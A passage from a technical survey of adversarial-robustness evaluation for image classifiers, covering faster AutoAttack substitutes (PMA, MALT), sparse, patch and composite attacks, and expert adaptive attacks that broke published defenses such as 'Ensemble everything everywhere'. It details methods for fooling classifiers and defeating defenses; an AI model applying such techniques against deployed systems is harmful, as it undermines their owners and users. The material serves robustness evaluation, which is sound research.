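PMA is fast enough that Xie and colleagues could test robust ImageNet models on a million images. They took the images from a collection of captioned web pictures, after removing broken links, icons and unusual images. The pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

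For the five leading models, relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on the new images, and the models ranked differently on the two sets. The researchers describe this drop as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. PGD with cross-entropy overestimated relative robustness by 3.6 to 11.9 points compared with PMA.

The kind of image is a more likely cause of the 40-point drop than the number of images. With 10,000 images and a share near 17%, the standard error is only about 0.4 points, and PMA gave 16.5% to 18.0% on a random sample of that size, so the number of images can't explain the drop. But many web pictures show nothing that belongs to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a prediction that was little more than a guess should be easy to change. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They ran further tests with CLIP, a model that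 matches images to captions, and PMA was again the strongest attack.

The researchers didn't run AutoAttack on all million images because they estimated it would take several months. If AutoAttack's 22,328 seconds were for the 10,000-image sample, the full set would take about 26 days per model, compared with about 20 hours for PMA.

### MALT: choosing better target classes

On ImageNet, AutoAttack's targeted attacks leave out 990 of the 999 wrong classes, and the class that is easiest to reach may be among those. AutoAttack picks its nine targets by their logits, while MALT, by Melamed and colleagues, chooses them more carefully. It estimates how far the image is from each class:

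distance to class i ≈ (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖.

The numerator is the gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes as the image changes. Suppose one class has a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 50, and another has a gap of 3 and a norm of 100. The distances are 0.04 and 0.03, so the second class is closer even though its logit is lower. The formula is exact for a linear classifier and ℓ2 distance. FAB uses the same idea at every step, while MALT applies it once, to the original image.

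MALT computes this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs Auto-PGD with targeted DLR against the nearest nine. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Computing the distance for all of ImageNet's classes instead of 100 left one model's accuracy under attack unchanged at 59.84%.

On four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet models, robust accuracy under the faster method was 0 to 0.07 points lower than under AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues measured average speed-ups of 3.5 times on CIFAR-100 and five times on ImageNet. They attribute the smaller speed-up on CIFAR-100 to more images being successfully attacked before AutoAttack's later stages.

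### What the savings consist of

One CIFAR-100 model appears in the tests of AutoAttack, Adaptive Auto Attack, PMA and MALT. The table gives its robust accuracy and the number of network passes per surviving image. For Adaptive Auto Attack, the pass counts are total passes divided by the number of surviving images.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy | Backward passes | Forward passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
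| AutoAttack | 36.88% | 1,900 | 7,827 | 9,727 |
| PMA+ | 36.85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| MALT | 36.81% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | 36.86% | 340 | 690 | 1,030 |
| PMA | 37.20% | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Except for PMA alone, the results differ by at most seven images out of 10,000. MALT and PMA+ save computation almost entirely by leaving out FAB and Square Attack. AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks alone would also need only 2,000 passes. MALT's better targets and PMA+'s better loss function make up for the small drop in strength from leaving out the other attacks. Of the three methods, only Adaptive Auto Attack needs far fewer gradients than the two Auto-PGD attacks.

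None of these methods includes a black-box attack, so they lose AutoAttack's check for gradient masking. Running Square Attack on 300 of the surviving images would restore it with only 1.5 million more forward passes, compared with the 37 million AutoAttack made on this model.

### How the unit changes the ranking

Researchers measure the computation an attack uses in steps, gradient evaluations, queries or GPU time, and an attack that uses little by one measure can use a lot by another. Square Attack needs no gradient evaluations, but its 5,000 queries require almost three times as many passes through the model as the 900 steps of targeted Auto-PGD, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass.

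The choice of unit can also change which of two whole evaluations appears to need less computation. On the three ImageNet models, Adaptive Auto Attack needed 2.7 to 2.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. MALT needs 1.9 times fewer, so it appears to need more computation than Adaptive Auto Attack. When forward passes are counted as well, the reduction is 4.3 to 4.8 times for Adaptive Auto Attack and 5.1 times for MALT.

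Steps are the least reliable unit of computation because one step of a multi-targeted attack may require nine gradients. AutoAE's ℓ∞ ensemble uses 633 steps, about an eighth of the 4,900 that Xie and colleagues count for AutoAttack. But if each MultiTargeted step in the ensemble takes nine gradients, the ensemble needs at least 3,657 backward passes, nearly twice AutoAttack's 1,900. The sixfold speed-up of Composite Adversarial Attacks falls to 2.4 times when measured against those 1,900 passes.

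Passes are a better unit, and Scionis and colleagues use them to set the budgets of their ensembles, but not every pass takes the same amount of work. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) observed in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that after a few steps of PGD, the values inside the network barely change from one step to the next. Their attack recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a set percentage, and otherwise reuses the old output. Reusing an output would block the gradient, so they manually pass an approximate gradient back through the layer.

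Hou and colleagues count the layer computations that an attack carries out in full, as a percentage of those in 20 ordinary steps. When both attacks were allowed the same amount of computation, theirs was stronger than PGD on three image datasets, especially when that amount was small. But the backward pass still has to go through the layers that the forward pass skips, so the attack probably saves a smaller share of time than of layer computations.

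GPU time includes all of this work, plus overheads such as computing the fingerprints for cycle detection. On one CIFAR-10 model, cycle detection saved 46% of the steps but only 35% of the time. Times also depend on the graphics card, the batch size and the code, so they are comparable only if the same researchers ran both attacks on the same machine.

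## Ensembles for sparse, patch and multiple perturbations

AutoAttack and its faster substitutes test defenses against changes that are small in every pixel (ℓ∞) or small overall (ℓ2). Broken pixels on a screen or a sticker on a road sign affect only a small part of an image, but can change that part by any amount. An attacker may also rotate the image, shift its colors, or combine several of these changes.

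Robustness to one kind of change often gives little protection against another. The CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabeled data keeps 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reduced its accuracy to 8.3% under a threat model that favors a few large changes.

AutoAttack's gradient attacks also have to be adapted, because they depend on the shape of the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack can move all the color values at once and clip each one separately. An attacker who may change only 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels also has to choose which 20, from more than 10⁴¹ possible sets. If two allowed images each change 20 pixels and have none of those pixels in common, the image halfway between them changes 40 and exceeds the limit. A gradient step usually changes more than 20 pixels and so leaves the allowed set, and projecting back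 may undo most of the step.

### ℓ1 Auto-PGD and the limits of the pixel range

The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all changes to an image's color values, which range from 0 to 1. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, which lets the attacker switch 12 values from 0 to 1 or change more values by smaller amounts.

Every color value must also stay between 0 and 1. Earlier versions of PGD for ℓ1 first projected the image onto the ℓ1 limit, then clipped color values to this range, which wastes part of the ℓ1 allowance. For example, suppose an image has just two color values, 0.8 and 0.5, and ε = 0.5. A gradient step raises them by 0.8 and 0.4.

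1. The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount λ from both changes until they add up to 0.5. With λ = 0.35, this leaves 0.45 and 0.05.
2. The first value can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches 1, so the cut leaves 0.2 and 0.05. The attack has used half its allowance.

The exact projection includes the pixel range when it looks for λ. If u is the image after the step and γᵢ is the room that value i has left in the direction of the change, λ must satisfy

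Σ max( 0, min( |uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ ) ) = ε.

Here λ is 0.1, the changes are 0.2 and 0.3, and the attack uses the full 0.5. Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never produces a point farther from the original image than the exact projection does, and often produces a closer one, so the older attacks could not reach parts of the allowed set. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute, and it strengthened nearly every attack they tried it on.

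The pixel range also affects which values an attack should change. Without it, the steepest step would apply the whole allowance ε to the single color value with the largest gradient. In a real image, that value soon reaches 0 or 1, and the attack has to move on to the value with the next-largest gradient. For a random image, the best step changes more than 2ε values on average, or over 24 at ε = 12.

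ℓ1 Auto-PGD begins more broadly, by moving a fifth of all color values. After every 4% of the run, it resets this number to two thirds of the number of values changed in the best image so far. The step size starts at ε. The attack divides it by 1.5 if the number of moving values has hardly fallen since the last check, and otherwise returns it to ε. It also spends the first 30% of its steps with an allowance of 3ε and the next 30% with 2ε. The points of highest loss probably lie on the edges of the allowed set, where they are hard to find from inside it.

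ℓ1-AutoAttack runs this attack five times with cross-entropy and five times with targeted DLR, for 100 steps each, and adds ℓ1 versions of FAB and Square Attack. Croce and Hein tested it on 12 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 12, using 1,000 images. As a comparison, they counted an image as broken if any of five other attacks broke it. ℓ1-AutoAttack did at least as well on eight models with less than half the computation. On the other four, it left accuracy 0.1 to 0.7 points higher. Some earlier evaluations had been far too generous. One defense with a reported accuracy of 59.63% fell to 7.6%, and a retrained copy of another fell from 81.18% to 15.1%.

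A black-box attack again proved valuable against the k-winners-take-all defense. A 100-step run of FAB left the defense's accuracy at 78.9%, almost the same as on unaltered images. The black-box Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%, and the whole ensemble reduced it to 16.9%.

### Random search for a few pixels

An ℓ1 limit doesn't fix how many pixels change. The ℓ0 threat model does, and it puts no limit on how much each of them changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, attack it without gradients:

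1. Pick k pixels at random and set each of their color channels to 0 or 1.
2. Swap some of them for other pixels, and give the new ones random colors.
3. Query the model. Keep the swap if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the run goes on.

A black-box attack limited to changing 50 of an ImageNet image's 50,176 pixels and making 10,000 queries caused two undefended networks to misclassify 98.2% and 95.8% of the images. The best white-box attack under the same pixel limit succeeded on 87.0% and 81.2%, although it could use the networks' gradients.

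Croce and colleagues also explain why the search needs so few queries. For a linear classifier with d on-off features, the expected number of queries to find k features that all rank among the m most useful is less than

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

ImageNet pictures have 150,528 color values. In a linear model, finding 50 that all rank in the top 15,000 takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average, while estimating the weight of every value would take about 150,000. Neural networks aren't linear, so these figures give only a rough idea of how many queries an attacker saves by settling for good values instead of the best ones.

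### Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, made gradients useful for this problem by separating where an image changes from how much. They write the change as

δ = p ⊙ m.

The magnitude p contains a possible change for every color value. The mask m is 1 for each pixel the attack changes and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies p and m entry by entry.

The magnitude only has to keep pixel values within the valid range, so ordinary PGD steps work for it. The mask can't change gradually, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel and moves the scores along their gradient. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask. For example, if k = 2 and four pixels have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, the mask selects the first two. If a step raises the third score to 1.6, the third pixel replaces the second.

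Most steps don't change the ranking, so the mask easily gets stuck. If it stays the same for three steps in a row and the model still answers correctly, the attack draws new random scores.

Sparse-PGD has two variants, which update the pixel colors p differently. The projected variant updates only the pixels currently in the mask, which matches the image the model sees. The unprojected variant updates all pixels, weighted by their scores, so that a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a useful color.

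Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected variant, the projected variant and Sparse-RS as a cascade, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Zhong and Liu left out most of Auto-PGD's additions to PGD because adaptive step sizes, momentum and the DLR loss brought no improvement here. Adaptive step sizes probably didn't help because the mask changes in jumps, so whether the loss has risen steadily is a poor guide to the right step size. Targeting classes one by one was also less effective than a longer untargeted attack with the same number of gradient computations. Because both gradient attacks use only the cross-entropy loss, they should fail on models with very large logits, and only Sparse-RS would reveal that such a model is vulnerable.

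The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 pixels:

| Training of the model | Unaltered images | Sparse-RS | Projected variant | Unprojected variant | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ (PORT) | 84.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| Against ℓ2 (FDA) | 91.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Against ℓ1 (ℓ1 Auto-PGD) | 80.7% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
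| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD is stronger than Sparse-RS on the models trained against ℓ1 and ℓ2, but it is weak against the two models trained on images it generated. On the better of these two, it overestimates robust accuracy by at least 20 points, which Zhong and Liu attribute to gradient masking. The 61.7% figure therefore comes almost entirely from Sparse-RS, which was still improving when it reached 10,000 iterations, so the true value could be considerably lower.

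On that model, the ensemble took 148 minutes for 1,000 images, so the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about a day. Newer sparse attacks use other methods to address the counting problem. σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the number of changed values with a smooth approximation that gradient-based methods can minimize.

### Patches and frames

A patch attack can change every pixel inside one small square and chooses where to put it. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels has 205 × 205 = 42,025 possible positions in an ImageNet picture. Sparse-RS searches over position and content together. Its untargeted version makes four changes to the patch's content, then tries one new position, keeping each change only if it lowers the loss. Early in the run, the patch can jump by up to three quarters of the image's width. This limit shrinks steadily to zero, and the last steps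 only refine the colors.

A frame attack changes only a thin border, so there is no position to choose. Croce and colleagues compared their random search with white-box gradient attacks on two undefended ImageNet networks, VGG and ResNet. The figures are the shares of images on which each attack succeeded:

| Threat model | Sparse-RS, VGG | Gradient attack, VGG | Sparse-RS, ResNet | Gradient attack, ResNet |
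|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 patch, any wrong class | 87.8% | 98.3% | 79.5% | 82.2% |
| 40 × 40 patch, chosen class | 72.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% | 94.8% |
| Frame 2 pixels wide, any wrong class | 90.2% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Frame 3 pixels wide, chosen class | 65.7% | 100% | 88.0% | 100% |

Gradient-based attacks outperformed random search (Sparse-RS) in every comparison here, unlike with scattered pixels, where Sparse-RS was stronger. Gradient-based attacks have trouble choosing among many separate locations, but filling a given area with the right colors is much like an ordinary ℓ∞ problem with a very large ε. An evaluator who used only Sparse-RS on frames would therefore overestimate robustness.

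Sparse-AutoAttack handles patches by scoring positions instead of pixels and placing a fixed pattern, such as a square, row, star or letter, at the highest-scoring ones. Zhong and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 model against patches of 5 × 5 pixels. Its accuracy was 72.9% under Sparse-RS, 73.1% under an older gradient attack and 55.9% under Sparse-AutoAttack. The projected variant of Sparse-PGD accounted for nearly all of the ensemble's effect. The model that had 61.7% accuracy against 20 scattered pixels had only 26.7% against one 5 × 5 patch, which covers 25 pixels.

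As of 2026, no patch ensemble seems to have the standing that AutoAttack has for ℓ∞. Sparse-AutoAttack comes closest, since it has fixed settings and combines gradients with random search. To standardize a patch ensemble, researchers would have to agree on the size and number of patches, and on whether the attacker makes a new patch for each image. Croce and colleagues also tested universal patches, where a single 50 × 50 patch, placed at random positions, has to make the classifier assign unseen images to a chosen class. Their patch-specific search succeeded 70.8% of the time on VGG, while patches made on another network succeeded at most 3.3% of the time.

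### Average, union and combined robustness

If an attacker can choose among several kinds of change, robust accuracy can mean several things. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. It then misclassifies images 1 to 3 under pixel noise, images 3 to 6 under rotation, and images 1 to 8 when both are applied to the same image.

| Measure | What the attacker does | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
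| Average | uses each kind of change equally often | (70% + 60%) / 2 = 65% |
| Worst single kind | uses whichever kind does most damage overall | 60% |
| Union | picks the better kind for each image | 40% |
| Combined | may apply both to the same image | 20% |

The figures never rise from one row to the next, as long as the combined attacker may also leave out a change. An attack ensemble measures the union. The combined threat model needs attacks that run in sequence. Composite Adversarial Attacks found that it can be much harsher, even for defenses that withstood each change separately.

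Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, for 2,880 evaluations. The types include attacks under the three ℓp limits, color shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortion and changes limited by a measure of perceived difference. To save time, the ℓp tests use only two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks.

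Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist, a small network trained against exactly that attack:

score = 100 × accuracy of the model / accuracy of the specialist.

A model that keeps 30% accuracy where the specialist keeps 60% scores 50. The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. The best worst-case score, which counts only the attack on which a model does worst, was 3.30, so that model's accuracy on its worst attack was at most 3.3%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so all 16 models did worse than guessing on their worst attacks.

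This result looks worse for the models than it is, because a successful attack can push any classifier below chance, and one very strong setting among 180 is enough to ruin the score. None of the models had trained on all the attacks, and the one that scored 3.30 had trained on 11.6% of them. Elastic distortions and pixel movements were the hardest to resist. However, the benchmark reports only the score under the worst single attack. If an image counted as correct only when the model withstood every attack on it, the score could be lower but not higher.

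Training also affects the average and worst-case scores differently. Dai and colleagues found that a million extra synthetic images raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score.

### Searching for the order of changes

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) study the combined threat model with an attack that applies up to six changes to the same image: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and ℓ∞ noise. They call it a composite adversarial attack, but it differs from Mao and colleagues' system. Each of the first five changes has a single setting, such as the rotation angle, which PGD adjusts within fixed limits.

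The order matters because the changes interact. Adding 0.2 to a color value of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Six changes have 720 possible orders. The attack learns a table Z instead of trying them all. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of change j in position i, and every row and every column adds up to 1.

1. Build a blended image. At each position, apply every change separately and mix the results according to that row's weights.
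2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the blended image with respect to Z.
3. Add the gradient to Z, take exponentials, and rescale the rows and columns in turn until they add up to 1 again.
4. Convert the table into an actual order by giving each position one change.

On a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, applying the five changes without noise left accuracy at 31.5% in random order and 21.3% in the learned order. Adding noise lowered these to 10.8% and 3.7%. Learning the order raised the attack success rate by an average of nine points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet.

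Part of this gain may come from extra computation. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, ran the same attack on five undefended CIFAR-10 networks and found that learning the order took 7.5 to 11 times as long as using a fixed order.

They then searched for a better fixed order in advance. Their program combines local search with NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm used in Composite Adversarial Attacks, and can include the same change more than once in a sequence. If a sequence includes two rotations, each is limited to 5 degrees instead of 10 to keep the total within the limit. On CIFAR-10, the search returned rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness. This sequence reduced the accuracy of the network used for the search to 30.1% in 46 seconds, compared with 43.3% in 51 seconds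 for the original fixed order and 20.6% in 381 seconds for the learned order. It also beat the original fixed order on the four other networks.

Sun and colleagues allowed the original attack only two steps per change, whereas Hsiung and colleagues used ten, so the comparison may overstate the new sequence's advantage. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the extra random starting points that repeated changes provide. But in their test on a defended model, splitting one rotation into three raised the success rate only from 8.3% to 9.7%.

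Hsiung's group runs a public leaderboard for these attacks, *CARBEN* (2022). Its top ImageNet model, trained on combined changes, has 36.21% accuracy against the five changes and 11.65% when noise is added. For a model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, the corresponding figures are 8.95% and 3.13%. Dai and colleagues object that rotating or recoloring a whole image is a weaker attack than adjusting each pixel's position or color, so it is unclear how well the leaderboard reflects robustness to multiple attacks.

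Hsiung and colleagues also argue that AutoAttack doesn't fully measure robustness, because it ranks RobustBench's top ten models quite differently from their attack. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.36 for the random-order version of their attack and 0.38 for the learned-order version. But the two versions' rankings correlated even less with each other, at 0.16, and with only ten models, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. The large drops in accuracy are much better evidence that ℓ∞ robustness doesn't extend to combined changes.

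### Segmentation and tabular data

Similar ensembles exist for other tasks. For models that label every pixel of an image, Croce, Singh and Hein's Segmentation Ensemble Attack (2023) runs Auto-PGD with several losses and keeps the most damaging result for each image. For tabular data, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's Constrained Adaptive Attack (2024) runs a gradient attack first, then an evolutionary search on the rows where that attack fails. Both steps must keep the relations between columns valid, such as a total equaling the sum of its parts.

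## Automated search compared with hand-built attacks on the same defenses

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so it is not very hard for an automated search to beat it on an unusual defense. An attack built by an expert who has studied the defense is a more demanding comparison. Researchers have tried both automated search and hand-built attacks on only a few defenses.

### How experts broke 13 defenses

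In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed all 13 defenses they chose from recent machine learning conferences, although most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. The team followed much the same process each time. They read the paper and code, listed reasons why the original evaluation might have failed, and tested those reasons. Then they wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimize, chose an attack to optimize it, and started again if the attack didn't work.

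The table gives six of the defenses, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the earlier attacks and under the new one:

| Defense | Earlier attacks | New attack | What the experts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks trained to disagree (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% | Step size, number of steps, restarts, a second attack |
| ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels | 35% | 15% | EOT with 40 gradients per step |
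| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients at every step instead of averaging finished attacks |
| Error-correcting codes, an ensemble of yes-or-no classifiers | 57% | under 5% | Removed unstable output layers, changed the loss, targeted nine classes |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, which pulls each class toward a fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% | A new loss, the distance to each class's point |
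| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a detector for each class | 30% | 11% | A new loss that uses only the detector that matters |

The experts only had to tune their attacks to break the ensemble of networks, and a program could have tried all of their changes. Tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps reduced it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, and running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. PGD still failed on the remaining images, so the experts switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. Repeating that attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

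Attacking asymmetrical adversarial training required more insight. This defense accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes, which doesn't help if that detector isn't the one for the predicted class. The new attack picks a target class, makes the classifier predict it, and then raises only that class's detector score.

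Tramèr and colleagues also found signs of failed attacks in the designers' own results. The reported accuracy of the error-correcting defense was nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn every image the same gray, so accuracy far above chance means that the attack failed. An automated search that only counts misclassified images does not use this kind of evidence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and cites AutoAttack as evidence. AutoAttack was evaluated on four of the defenses that the paper attacked by hand, and on two of them it succeeded only partially, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. The paper also argues that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, which applies equally to a search over a fixed list of attacks. But the hand-built attacks used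 only known tools, and a search works by recombining known tools.

### Three defenses attacked both ways

Yao and colleagues compared Adaptive AutoAttack with hand-built attacks on three CIFAR-10 defenses. In each case the search space did not contain the hand-built attack.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Searched attack | Hand-built attack | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues (ε = 0.03) | 77.64% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight | 36.9%, or 31.6% with added black-box attacks | 296 or 659 minutes |
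| Xiao and colleagues (ε = 8/255) | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% | 828 minutes |
| Hu and colleagues (ε = 8/255) | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% | 502 minutes |

Stutz and colleagues train a network to be unsure about adversarial images, and reject any image on which its confidence is low. The attack therefore has to make the network confident in a wrong answer, which maximizing cross-entropy doesn't necessarily do. For example, a ten-class network might give the correct class a probability of 0.01 and every wrong class 0.11 on altered image A. On altered image B, it might give the correct class 0.04 and one wrong class 0.95. Cross-entropy is 4.6 for A and 3.2 for B, so an attack that maximizes it would choose A, which the defense would reject. The hinge loss on probabilities, the highest wrong probability minus the correct one, is 0.10 for A and 0.91 for B, so an attack that maximizes it would choose B, which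 the defense would accept.

The search selected Auto-PGD with this hinge loss, and Square Attack broke more images. The designers' own attack uses a similar objective, plus a backtracking rule that the search space doesn't include. Accuracy under the search's three-attack ensemble was 7.9 points higher than the designers' best result. Extending the ensemble to eight attacks took six more hours of searching and brought accuracy to 4.7 points below that result.

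Xiao and colleagues designed the k-winners-take-all defense, tested here with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and saw it jump between flat stretches, even though they had changed the input by at most 0.1%. They therefore estimated the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps. This took two million points per image, compared with 5,000 queries for Square Attack. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, from the 50.0% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

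Yao and colleagues identified this attack as NES and removed it from the search space for the comparison. The search still reached 2.31%, which they attribute to a more suitable loss.

Hu and colleagues built a detector with two tests. The prediction must stay stable when the detector adds random noise to the image, and an attack must be able to change the prediction within a few steps. Ordinary images pass both tests. An adversarial image close to the decision boundary fails the first, and one that the network classifies with high confidence fails the second. The designers' adaptive attack used a sum of four loss terms to try to satisfy every requirement at once.

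Tramèr and colleagues solved the problem in two stages. They first ran PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial image x′, then looked for a point on the line between it and the original x:

x_α = α x′ + (1 − α) x.

The attack chooses α by binary search. If x_α passes the noise test but lies too far past the boundary, the attack moves it toward the original, and if it lies too close, the attack moves it toward x′. This search replaced an earlier version that tried 1,000 values of α, took several minutes per image and sometimes failed because the right value was below 0.0001.

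The automated search couldn't build this attack, because each attack in its ensembles starts from the original image. The search instead found PGD with the L1 loss, which only lowers the score of the correct class. Yao and colleagues explain that this relatively weak attack gets past the detector because it doesn't make the network overconfident.

### How fair the comparison is

The search drew on some of the expert work it was compared with, because Yao and colleagues chose its parts by analyzing existing hand-built attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues. One of these parts, logit matching, had already broken a detector based on ideas similar to Hu's. Removing a single attack from the search space therefore doesn't remove everything the experts had learned about a defense.

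Yao and colleagues' search found substitutes even without the winning attack, but two of the three tests were easy. AutoAttack had already reduced the Xiao and Hu models to about 5% and 6% accuracy, and the search closed a little over half of the remaining gap to the expert's result. The Stutz defense is better evidence, because AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 50 points and the search found most of that error.

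The search did worse on model A9, which also combines k-winners-take-all with adversarial training. When the time limit ruled out NES, the search found no substitute that was nearly as effective, and its figure was at least 46 points too high.

The conditions also differed in ways that make small gaps hard to interpret:

- The searched attacks had 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, while the attack on k-winners-take-all used two million points per image.
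- Yao and colleagues list only the Stutz model as available from its designers, so the Xiao and Hu networks may not be the ones that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.
- The search assumes an attacker who knows the model's implementation but not its training data or training method. Experts read the paper as well.
- The hand-built attacks on the Stutz defense came from its designers. An outside expert might have found stronger ones.

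Three defenses is also a very small sample, and only two of them are among the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues studied. A cleaner test would use defenses published after the search space was fixed.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

One such defense appeared three years later. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined three ideas:

1. Make copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4. Add noise and small random shifts, then feed all the copies to the network together.
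2. Attach a classifier to many of the network's layers. An attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier layers with the right answer.
3. Combine the layers' answers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer.

CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. For each class, it then subtracts the highest score that any layer gave that class. The final score for the class is a value from the middle of the list, such as the median. In this example an attacker has fooled one layer of three:

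| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Plain average | 3 | 8.7 | 0 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The plain average gives "car", and CrossMax gives "dog". But each of CrossMax's final scores depends on only a few of the logits, and which logits matter changes with the image, which makes it hard for gradient descent to progress.

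Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, using a model that had no adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best existing defense. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could recognize as the target class, an effect researchers had previously seen in robust models.

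Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two signs of gradient masking before they built an attack. The loss surface was full of spikes, mostly from the random changes to the input. The original evaluation also found only 60% of the adversarial examples planted by the test of Zimmermann and colleagues. They then trained the defense with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset, repeating every measurement ten times:

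| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Add EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Add more steps, more gradients per step and the hinge loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one with Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attacker computes the adversarial image entirely on the copy and then tries it on the real defense, whereas BPDA would have kept CrossMax on the forward pass. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than attacking the defense directly. The final version used up to 400 steps with up to 100 gradients each, or at most 40,000 gradients per image.

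AutoAttack can't replace CrossMax with an average, and its settings can't adapt to this much randomness. On CIFAR-10, the gap between AutoAttack and the full PGD attack is 50 points, of which 29 come from changes to the steps, the number of gradients and the loss. Adaptive AutoAttack could have made those changes. The other 21 points come from replacing CrossMax, though this split depends on the order in which the experts made the changes. Adaptive AutoAttack's 2021 search space doesn't include that replacement, because it allows a layer to be removed only if the input and output have the same dimensions, and CrossMax turns many rows of logits into one. A trained BPDA substitute might have helped, but Yao and colleagues' search predates the defense.

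The hand-built attack also had a serious error at first. An earlier version of the report by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr gave a robust accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced this to the attack measuring the limit of 8/255 in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so 20 rounds could change a pixel by up to 160/255. In the corrected version, one script saves the images and a separate one tests them against the original defense and data.

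Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defense, using attacks that stayed within the limit. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience classified one altered image of a house as a road, as the model had, but they saw only two such images and chose from a short list of classes. Even if he is right about some images, the corrected attack still refutes the original 48% figure for the version that Zhang and colleagues could train.

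### Diffusion purification and inaccurate gradients

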